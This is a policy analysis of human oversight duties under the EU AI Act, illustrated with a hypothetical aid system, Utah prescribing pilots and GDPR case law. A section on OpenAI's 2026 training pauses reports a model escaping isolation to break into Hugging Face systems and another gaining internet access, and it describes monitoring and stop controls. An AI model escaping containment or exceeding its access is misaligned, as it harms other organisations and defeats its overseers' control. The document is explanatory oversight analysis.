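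For the sleeping patient, the instructions might say that someone must be able to hear the alarm and respond within a set time. The technical documentation would explain how the manufacturer chose that limit and what evidence supports it. If a patient is later harmed, investigators can compare the manufacturer's assumptions with what happened.

AESIA lists 32 items that can help with this paperwork. Twenty are for the provider, eleven are for the deployer, and one, on biometric identification, is for both. Many of the provider's items are manuals on monitoring the system against one of the Act's other requirements, such as record-keeping or cybersecurity. None of the 32 is an estimate of how long a person has to react or how many cases a person can check. A provider could produce them all and still have an oversight plan that fails when the workload is high, so it should add both estimates.

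### Loosening oversight in stages

A provider can also plan for the level of oversight to change as evidence accumulates. A pilot in the US state of Utah, where EU law does not apply, is one example. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began using AI to issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. The AI prescribes only topical treatments. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's clinicians handle other medicines.

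ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | One physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

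KSL instead puts the second stage at roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to about 600. Given the company's minimum length for each stage, the third can't begin before 28 December 2026.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets a twelve-month pilot and requires Nolla to have an effective plan to monitor and minimise known and potential risks. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. It must also send the state monthly reports. The agreement is expressly not an endorsement of the technology. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude its liability for physical harm that the AI's outputs cause.

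The condition of no serious adverse events in the first 100 patients can miss uncommon harms. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 100 on average would have about a 37% chance of meeting it. Over 500 patients the chance falls below 1%, but by then the AI has prescribed to most of them without prior approval. This is tolerable for acne creams, where serious harm should be rare, but would be reckless for insulin.

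Utah set stricter thresholds for another company, Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which they review before the decisions take effect, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Legion's system has to pass patients to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts or signs of mania, and missing such a case could be far more serious than choosing the wrong acne cream. The stricter thresholds are an example of oversight in proportion to risk.

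The US consumer group Public Citizen objects to the staged approach itself in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), sent in May before Nolla's pilot began. It warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". A rough calculation supports the concern. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and made the same mistake in ten of them, a 10% sample would contain one of the ten on average, and none in about a third of months. Nolla's review of every reported side effect would catch some of the rest, but it would miss a treatment that doesn't work and that the patient stops taking without telling anyone.

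Article 14 does not rule out a staged plan, provided the measures at every stage are commensurate with the risk and the provider identifies them before the system goes on sale. AESIA's preference for prior approval would weigh against the later, looser stages in a system that can refuse people aid. A provider that adopts a staged plan should also specify when oversight becomes stricter again. AESIA asks for special attention in staff training whenever there is new data or a new model version. These events are also a good reason to return to full prior review, because the agreement rates that justified looser oversight were measured on the old version.

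## What does oversight require during training and testing?

Article 14 requires oversight only while a high-risk system is in use, so it does not require anyone to watch or stop a training run. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the whole AI Act until the provider places the system or model on the market or puts it into service, although other EU law, such as data protection law, still applies. The 2019 guidance calls for people to check data and test results during training and testing, but a software company does not break the Act by training an aid system without human checks.

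In practice, the exclusion postpones the Act's requirements on data, testing and documentation more than it removes them. When the company wants to sell the system, it has to show that it met those requirements, and much of the proof can only come from the training stage. If nobody recorded who labelled the old case files, or which errors the developers found and left in, nobody can reliably reconstruct that information two years later.

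Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions from the AI Act. Running the aid system on closed files is development, but if a department tries it on live applications before launch, Article 60 applies. The company needs the market surveillance authority's approval for its test plan and the applicants' informed consent. The provider and deployer must both oversee the test through qualified people who can reverse or disregard the system's output. Consent is the weak part of this protection, because a family that needs rent money by Friday may agree to anything. The department should therefore offer applicants the ordinary procedure without a longer wait.

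### Duties on data, tests and later changes

Articles 9 to 15 form the core of the conformity assessment that a high-risk system must pass before sale (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). Several of these articles require human judgement during training, although they do not use the word "oversight".

Under Article 10, the provider must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps against them. It must also state what the data are supposed to measure and identify any gaps in them. A statistical test can show that the department approved fewer self-employed applicants, but the company has to ask someone who handled the files to find out whether those applicants needed aid less often or just had worse paperwork.

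Article 9, which also governs risk management at design, requires tests before the system goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. Otherwise, a provider could choose its metrics after seeing the results and nearly always find a metric that made the system look good. The technical documentation must include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

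Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after launch to eliminate or reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data the system later receives. In the aid system, a loop could start when caseworkers follow a mistaken recommendation to refuse aid. The refusal enters the case records, the company retrains the system on those records, and the next version learns from another example of the same mistake.

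Overrides break this loop only if caseworkers notice the mistake. As a further check, caseworkers could decide a random 5% of applications (ten files at 200 applications a day) without seeing the recommendation. The company could compare these decisions with the system's recommendations and with the decisions on the other 95%. A large difference would suggest that the system is swaying caseworkers' judgement.

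An approved system may also need a new assessment after retraining. Under Article 43(4), the provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is broadly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The company might specify that the aid system will learn from new cases every quarter but the threshold and the types of data will stay the same.

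Someone still has to check each version against those limits. For the aid system, that person works for the company, because the Act lets providers of most Annex III systems assess their own systems. The pump's manufacturer would have to involve its notified body.

### Where people step in

People make the most far-reaching choice before training, when they decide what the system should learn to predict. The aid system could predict what a caseworker would have decided, or whether a family will fall into social exclusion within a year. The department has thousands of old decisions to train on, but a system that imitates them will repeat the department's habits. Predicting exclusion is closer to the purpose of the aid, but it needs follow-up data that the department may not have. The technical documentation must describe what the system is designed to optimise for, so an auditor can at least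 see which option the provider chose.

Next, people label past cases with the answer the system should learn. Two experienced caseworkers should label a sample independently, and a third should settle the disagreements. If the first two disagree on 15% of files, 95% accuracy measured against one caseworker's labels is weak evidence that the system's answers are correct.

After a training run, developers test the system on files it has not seen. Software can count the errors, but a person has to read the wrong refusals to find out what they have in common. Developers may then correct labels, collect more data or exclude some kinds of case from scoring. They need fresh test files for each round of repairs, because repeatedly adjusting a system against the same files fits it to those files in particular.

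*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of work systemic oversight. People look at how a system performs across many cases and then recalibrate, redesign or retrain it, whereas in real-time oversight they correct a single output. The paper's definition of oversight is therefore wider than Article 14's.

If a new version is worse than the old one, the developers can stop training, return to a saved version and start again. This is easy for the aid system as long as they have kept the earlier version and its data. Training uses only stored files, so no applicant is affected while the developers decide what to do.

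### One threshold and two kinds of error

Suppose the aid system gives each application a need score from 0 to 100. Someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which the system starts recommending aid. The invented figures below show the results for 1,000 test applications, of which 600 qualify for aid and 400 do not.

| Threshold | Wrongly refused | Wrongly granted | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
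| 30 | 30 | 180 | 210 |
| 50 | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| 70 | 250 | 20 | 270 |

A developer who wants the highest accuracy would choose a threshold of 50, because it produces the fewest errors. That choice treats a wrong refusal and a wrong grant as equally bad. Lowering the threshold to 30 spares 70 families a wrong refusal and adds 100 wrong grants. That is better if a wrong refusal is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrong grant (100 ÷ 70). A family that can't pay its rent probably loses far more than the department loses on one mistaken payment, so there is a good case for 30. Choosing the threshold is a public policy decision, and officials should make it and put their names to it.

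The totals also don't show how the errors are distributed among applicants. Suppose 100 of the 600 qualifying applicants are self-employed, and they receive 40 of the 100 wrong refusals at a threshold of 50. The system then wrongly refuses 40% of them, compared with 12% of the other 500. If they receive 15 of the 30 wrong refusals at a threshold of 30, the rates fall to 15% and 3%. Both groups are better off, but the self-employed are now five times as likely as the others to be wrongly refused, compared with about three times as likely before, so the company still has to repair the data.

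### Testing the overseers before release

A provider that tests only the software does not know whether the planned oversight works. Article 9 requires tests to ensure that the system complies with the other requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14. It is therefore reasonable to read the Act as requiring some test of oversight, though it prescribes no method or pass mark. The draft standard will add to this, since DIN lists one clause on awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and another on testing for it, though the second is less than a page long.

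In AESIA's "forced error" mode, the aid system might deliberately propose an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the pump might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. To pass, the official or doctor must notice the mistake, mark it as wrong and enter the correct value. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a deliberate mistake in live use could lead to a real error.

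In a trial for the aid system, again with invented figures, eight caseworkers from the department that will use the system could each review 100 files at their normal pace, with five seeded errors in each set. If together they catch 28 of the 40 errors, the detection rate is 70%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%, so the company shouldn't treat 70% as precise.

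The detection rate is also only half of the result. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people can miss a real problem or see one that isn't there. Suppose the eight caseworkers also wrongly change 38 of the 760 correct recommendations, or 5%. In live use, 1,000 recommendations with 50 errors would then turn out as follows:

- The caseworkers correct 35 of the 50 errors and miss 15.
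- They spoil about 48 of the 950 correct recommendations.
- The department ends up with about 63 errors, 13 more than if nobody had checked.

This could still be an improvement if most of the corrected errors were wrong refusals and most of the new errors were wrong grants, so the trial should record the two kinds separately.

Testing should also show why people missed an error. Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers had the right information, noticed it, interpreted it correctly and were able to act on it. These failures need different remedies. If the screen left out an applicant's employment status, the provider has to change the interface, but if caseworkers overlooked it at the end of a long day, they need fewer files.

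Trials like this probably overstate how well overseers perform, because the overseers know they are being tested. Obvious mistakes, such as a large payment to a wealthy family, make the test easier still. The provider should also seed errors that the system made during development, including refusals that look reasonable. Before the trial, it should set the pass mark, as it must for its other metrics, and decide what will happen if the caseworkers fail.

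### When another company trained the model

The model inside a high-risk system may have been trained by a company other than the system's provider. Punzi and colleagues worked with an Italian bank's developers and compliance staff on a recruitment system built around another company's general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The provider of the finished high-risk system remains responsible for compliance, even if it lacks the technical information to prove compliance.

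If the aid system used such a model, the software company could set the threshold, test the results and run trials with caseworkers, but it could not relabel the model's training data or roll back its training. Article 53 entitles the company to documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations, but this may not explain why the system keeps refusing self-employed applicants. If the company can't find the cause, it may have to choose another model.

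The Act has separate rules for companies that train general-purpose models. They must document how they trained and tested each model, with some exceptions for open-source releases. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if training it takes more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will, which may be well before training ends.

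Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from development. They must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Article 55 does not require them to name an overseer who has the power to stop a training run.

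The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, comes closer. It is voluntary, but signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. Signatories set trigger points in advance, such as an amount of computing or a stage of development, at which they run lighter evaluations. They also commit to proceed with development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. Each signatory defines "acceptable" itself, and the code sets no time limit for halting a run.

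OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company aligns its practices with the code. The April 2025 version of its older *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

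### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

Events at OpenAI in 2026 showed why the power to stop training matters more for these models than for the aid system. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and may run code and use online tools as it learns, so it can cause harm before release.

In July an OpenAI model escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the main model involved as an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Article 2(8) would probably exclude such a model from the AI Act, even though this one harmed another company.

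On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company also announced stricter rules under which automated monitors were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then had to pause the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

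On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours. That was roughly two hours longer than the August rule allowed, unless staff had first dismissed the alert as a false alarm.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, notes that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, an "aspirational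 north star" and did not claim to have them yet.

On 28 September OpenAI also delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes its head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. As with the aid department's choice of threshold, people had to decide how much of one fault to accept to reduce another.

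OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the safeguards that now apply from training to release. Frontier models are trained without internet access, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Output also stops if the control system itself fails. According to 日本時事新聞, the stop works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function into their own programs.

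The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job. On 20 September a person was investigating within about 18 minutes, but the job still ran for more than two hours. If staff spent most of that time deciding whether to stop it, a faster switch would have helped much less than a clear rule on when to stop and staff willing to interrupt an expensive run on incomplete evidence.

OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). People could not read all of this activity, so four automated layers check it before people respond. The first uses probes that read signals inside the model, and the last is an automated investigation. If these layers miss something, the people responding will probably never see it, so OpenAI tests the layers on recorded incidents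 and simulated attacks.

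## What must the people overseeing a running system be able to do?

Article 14(4) of the AI Act lists five things that overseers must be able to do while a high-risk system is in use: understand and monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override that output, and interrupt the system. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate," to do these things. A provider that gives caseworkers a clear warning has probably met this duty, even if one of them ignores it. Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for assigning capable people to oversee the system.

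### Understanding the system and noticing faults

Under point (a), overseers must properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and be able to monitor its operation well enough to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance.

A caseworker would need to know, for example, that the aid system wrongly refuses self-employed applicants more often than others, and that it has no information about jobs lost after the application date. Caseworkers depend on the provider for such facts. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the Act, notes that providers must disclose how performance varies between groups of people. If another company supplies the model inside the system, the provider may not have the facts either, and Punzi and colleagues warn that the deployer may struggle to oversee the system as a result.

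Noticing an anomaly is harder than it sounds, because one person sees so few cases. Suppose eight caseworkers each handle 25 files a day, and the system normally recommends refusing 20% of them. A faulty update then raises the rate to 35%:

| | Usual refusals per day | After the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| One caseworker (25 files) | 5 | about 9 |
| Whole department (200 files) | 40 | 70 |

By chance, a caseworker would see nine or more refusals on about one working day a month, so a single bad day proves little. But the whole department would almost never see 70 in a day by chance. Someone therefore has to check the department-wide figures every day. Caseworkers also need to know whom to call when a pattern looks wrong, because they can't repair the model themselves.

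### Staying aware of automation bias

Under point (b), overseers must be able to remain aware that people tend to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. This applies in particular to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, such as the aid system.

AESIA warns that people may trust an AI system more readily than they would trust another person. Besides tests with deliberate errors, it recommends training in the work the system supports. This is sensible, because a caseworker who doesn't know the aid rules well has nothing to compare a recommendation with. AESIA also wants deployers to check that staff have absorbed the training.

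Point (b) requires only awareness of automation bias, and a caseworker can be aware of the bias and still show it. A warning banner might satisfy the literal wording, but staff who see the same banner 25 times a day will soon stop reading it. A more demanding design would have caseworkers record a provisional view before they see the recommendation. This takes time, so the department might do it for only some files. It would have to choose them at random, because if the prompt appeared only before refusals, caseworkers could infer the recommendation from it.

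Overseers can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a system even when its decision is logical, as the economist Johannes Walter points out in Andrews' *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. A caseworker who has accepted one bad refusal might start overriding good ones, a risk that point (b) doesn't mention. Walter adds that professional training may not help people evaluate AI advice. Judges, for example, know the law thoroughly, but little research exists on how to improve their use of such advice.

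### Interpreting the output

Point (c) requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools and methods available. For example, the aid system's need score out of 100 may only rank families against each other. A caseworker might misread a score of 45 as a 45% chance of social exclusion, or assume that a family with a score of 90 is twice as likely to fall into exclusion as one with 45.

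AESIA recommends that explanations move from the general picture to the individual case, use language suited to the reader, and include counterfactuals, which state what would have to change for the result to be different. For a family refused aid, a counterfactual might be that the system would have recommended aid if the file had contained the March income statement, so the caseworker knows to ask for it.

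A counterfactual describes how the system behaves, which may not match the aid rules. Suppose the screen shows that the same family would have received aid if the applicant had been an employee. That explanation may be accurate and still be a good reason to distrust the output.

### Two people for biometric identification

Under Article 14(5), at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system. Such systems identify people by comparing them with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. For example, a camera system might compare faces in a crowd with photographs of wanted people.

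AESIA describes identification as a search through an entire population and contrasts it with "recognition" within a limited group, such as controlling access to a building. Providers should be careful with this distinction, because the Act's definition sets no minimum size for the database. The Act separately treats verification, which only checks that someone is who they claim to be. A stadium camera that compares every visitor with a list of 200 banned fans is still identifying people.

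The word "separately" matters because a second checker who sees the first one's answer may go along with it. Suppose each of two checkers would wrongly confirm 20 out of 100 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, about four false matches will get past both. If the second checker always follows the first, all 20 will. Real results probably fall in between, because a close lookalike tends to fool both people. Requiring both to agree also means losing more correct matches. If each checker independently rejects 10% of them, the pair loses 19%.

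The two-person requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption needs a basis in law, so a police force can't grant it to itself. But police and border authorities are likely to be among the main users of the systems the requirement covers, so it could apply in few cases if many countries legislate for the exemption.

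The exemption removes only the second check from Article 14's requirements. Police who use such a system on recorded footage face further limits under Article 26(10) (European Commission, *Article 26*). When they search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours. They also may not base a decision that has adverse legal effects on anyone solely on the system's output.

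### What the deployer has to do

The other paragraphs of Article 26 cover deployers generally. They start to apply on the same dates as Article 14, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* confirms. For the aid department, the main duties look like this:

| Duty under Article 26 | What it means for the department |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to its instructions | Check applications only of the kinds the provider specifies |
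| Assign capable overseers | Choose, train and support the caseworkers |
| Ensure that input data under its control are relevant and representative | Find out why self-employed applicants' income records are incomplete |
| Monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents | Compare refusal rates and tell the provider about a sudden change |
| Suspend use if the system may present a risk | Return to processing applications by hand |
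| Keep the automatic logs under its control | Store them for at least six months |
| Use only systems registered in the EU database | Check the entry before launch |
| Inform people that they are subject to the system | Tell applicants |

Overseers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act doesn't define these terms. For a caseworker, competence presumably means knowing the aid rules, and training means learning how this particular system works and fails. Authority should include the power to reject a recommendation without first asking a manager. Support must include enough time to use that competence, training and authority.

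The threshold for suspending use is fairly low: the deployer must do so if it has reason to consider that the system, used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The duty to suspend use falls on the organisation, even though the overseer has the power to stop the system. A caseworker who spots a discriminatory pattern may not be entitled to suspend the system for the whole region, so the department should decide beforehand who is.

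Suspending the pump takes more preparation. A hospital can withdraw a faulty model, but its patients still need insulin that evening, so nurses have to be ready to inject it.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. If a family appeals in November against a refusal from March, a department that deletes its logs after six months will have lost them in September. Article 26 also requires the period to be appropriate to the system's purpose. For decisions that people can challenge, the logs should last at least until every appeal is over.

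### Describing oversight before first use

Before it first uses the system, the department must assess the likely impact on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires this of public bodies, and of private organisations that provide public services, for all Annex III systems except those used in critical infrastructure. It also requires the assessment from deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the provisions as primarily about credit and insurance, which understates how much of the public sector they cover. A public hospital needs no such assessment for the insulin pump, because the pump is high-risk as a regulated product rather than under Annex III.

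The assessment must cover how and how often the department will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm them and what happens if it does, including how people can complain. It must also cover how the department implements human oversight "according to the instructions for use". A useful description would include the number of caseworkers, their daily caseload and who watches the pooled figures. If the department later cut its eight caseworkers to five, each would have 40 files a day instead of 25, and the department would have to update the description.

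The department must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but Article 27 does not require the authority's approval before the system is used. The assessment's value therefore depends on someone reading it critically.

The July 2026 amendments, as adopted (Council of the EU, 2026), let a deployer cite or copy the relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment instead of rewriting them. Member states may be free to ask for more. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum standard for public-sector deployers, whereas the duties on providers are fully harmonised. If that is right, Spain could require the department to publish its assessment, but could not require the software company to add oversight features beyond those Article 14 requires.

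### What changed in the AI literacy duty

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not. Until July 2026, they had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with a weaker duty to support the development of that literacy.

The recitals of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the lawmakers' reasons. Organisations had reported that a strict duty did not suit all of them, and data indicated that it particularly burdened smaller companies. In return, public bodies took on more of the work. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

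In *AI literacy*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says Article 4 does not require standardised courses, external certificates or an AI officer. It still recommends that organisations document what they do, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of their duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. Its suggested training starts with the basics of data and AI and ends with material specific to each person's role, which is where an overseer's training would fit.

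None of this lowers the standard for overseers of high-risk systems. The amending regulation changes Articles 25 and 27 but not Article 26, so overseers will still need appropriate competence and training. A department couldn't justify using an untrained overseer by citing the softer wording of Article 4. Until December 2027, however, only the Article 4 duty applies to the aid system.

### Must the deployer carry out the provider's measures?

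Article 14(3) lets a provider leave some oversight measures to the deployer, but it is disputed whether the deployer must then carry them out. According to AESIA, the provider supplies the measures and the deployer must implement them. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that "deployers are not required to implement those measures in practice". If they are right, the software company could specify a limit of 140 cases per caseworker per day, and the department could lawfully ignore it.

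Gardhouse and colleagues give three reasons. They accept that deployers must follow the instructions for use, but think this general duty "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms". They read the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) as a duty to observe passively and to suspend use if a risk arises. They also think deployers' only explicit duty on oversight is to assign it to competent people. AESIA presents its position as the meaning of Article 14(3), without arguing for it.

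The wording of Article 26 mostly supports AESIA. Under paragraph 1, deployers "shall take appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. Article 13 requires those instructions to include the human oversight measures. A department that disregards one of those measures is therefore not using the system as instructed. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss the duty to follow instructions but cite Article 13(1), which binds providers, rather than Article 26(1).

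Paragraph 3 supports the same reading. It leaves deployers free to arrange their own staff and work "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The department can therefore choose how to implement the measures, such as which caseworkers to use and on what shifts, but the wording suggests that it must implement them. Article 27 also supports this reading, because it requires public deployers to describe how they implement oversight according to the instructions.

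The opposing view has some support, since no sentence in Article 26 states outright that deployers shall implement the provider's measures. Paragraph 2, by contrast, directly requires them to assign overseers. Paragraph 3 protects a freedom and does not itself create a duty. The instructions may also describe a measure without requiring anyone to take it. If they say that "adequate staffing supports effective oversight", an authority would struggle to prove that a department with five caseworkers had breached them.

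On balance, deployers probably do have to carry out measures that the instructions state as conditions of use, and Gardhouse and colleagues are right mainly about vague ones. The extent of the duty then depends on how the provider words the instructions. A provider that wants its limit respected should write that one person must not review more than 140 cases in a seven-hour day. But strict conditions make a system more expensive to run and harder to sell, so the provider has a commercial reason to write looser ones. The Commission's promised guidelines on the high-risk requirements may clarify the question.

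### When is a decision "solely automated"?

Article 26(3) also leaves the deployer's other duties under EU law intact. An important one for the aid department is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

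A refusal of public aid clearly has legal effects, so whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on whether the caseworker's involvement stops the decision from being solely automated. In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 through token human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In Andrews' article, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer likewise notes that the GDPR already requires a "meaningful" level of involvement.

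This narrows the contrast that Baum and Laux draw between Article 22 and the effective oversight required by Article 14. A caseworker who signs refusals without reading them might satisfy the wording of Article 22, but not the regulators' reading of it. The two articles still differ in timing, since Article 22 applies when someone is subject to a decision, while Article 14 obliges the provider to make oversight possible before anyone uses the system.

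The Court of Justice widened the rule in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score, and it declined to disclose how it had weighted the factors behind it. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the score counted only as preparation for the lender's decision, the applicant would usually get no explanation of it, because the lender usually can't give one and the agency would not have to.

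Baum and Laux note that whether a score or recommendation legally counts as a decision is a separate question from the person's causal role in the process. After SCHUFA, the aid system's recommendation might count as one even though a caseworker signs every refusal. SCHUFA passed its score to another organisation, whereas the department both runs the system and decides. But the concern about people who decide in name only applies equally within one office.

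The Court set no percentage for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement proves little by itself. Caseworkers who accept 198 of 200 recommendations may be rubber-stamping them, or the system may be very good. The random sample that caseworkers decide without seeing the recommendation, which helps against feedback loops, would also help distinguish these two cases. If caseworkers reach the system's answer in 85% of those files but accept it in 99% of files where they can see it, they are probably relying heavily on the recommendation.

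In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted that argument in 2021. The appeal court found that the human review was little more than a symbolic act, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. It also ordered Ola to disclose more about the fraud scores and earnings profiles behind its automated decisions.

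These rulings don't bind courts in other countries, and they depended on what the companies could prove. But they suggest that a department should keep evidence of who reviewed a refusal, what training that person had, which documents they opened and how often they changed the outcome. The department will also need much of this evidence to show that it has complied with Article 26(2).

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would set out when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not make this change, since according to its title in the Official Journal it amends the AI Act and the regulations on civil aviation and machinery, but not the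 GDPR. The rewording is in a separate proposal that appears not to have been adopted by early December 2026, so the existing Article 22 still applies. The change to the contract exception would matter more to lenders than to the aid department. Public aid does not normally rest on a contract, so a department that wanted to refuse applications without meaningful human involvement would probably still need a law that authorises it.

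## How are override, reversal and stop functions meant to work?

Human involvement protects an applicant only if the person can change the outcome. Points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4) cover this power, and AESIA regards them as the two that determine how much oversight people have. In the European Commission's consolidated text, point (d) lets overseers decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under point (e), they must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or to interrupt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

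### Five acts that need different preparation

The Act does not define these verbs. In their ordinary sense they describe five different actions, and a department that has prepared for one may be unable to perform the others.

| Act | Example in the aid system | What the software needs | What the department needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not using the system | A caseworker decides an unusual application by hand from the start | A way to process a file without a score | Staff who know the aid rules and have time to apply them |
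| Disregarding an output | A caseworker leaves a recommendation unused and decides from the documents | A hold, so that the recommendation has no effect by itself | Permission to decide without it |
| Overriding an output | A caseworker replaces the proposed amount with another | A field for the human decision, which later steps obey | Authority for the caseworker to set the amount |
| Reversing an output | The department withdraws a refusal from March and pays the arrears | A record of the earlier state and of everything the refusal set off | Power to reopen the decision, and money for the arrears |
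| Stopping the system | No more recommendations go out | A stop function that works even if the main software has frozen | A manual process that can take over |

Disregarding an output works only if the system does not act on it by default. For example, if the software sends out every refusal that nobody has objected to by five o'clock, a caseworker who ignores a refusal has in effect approved it.

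Point (d) applies in any particular situation, so a caseworker must be able to take one difficult file out of the system while it processes the day's other 199 as usual. A switch that turns the system off for the whole region is not enough.

The meaning of "reverse" is less certain, but it probably means undoing an output that has already taken effect. If it only meant turning a refusal into an approval, it would add little to "override". The draft standard prEN 18229-3 supports keeping the two apart, since DIN lists separate clauses headed "Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition". DIN lists no heading for deciding not to use the system at all.

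These headings don't show what a provider would have to build. The four clauses take up about two pages in total, and *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, the entry for the same draft from the British standards body BSI, describes it as not specific to any sector. Providers will probably still have to work out for themselves what reversal means for a payment or a dose.

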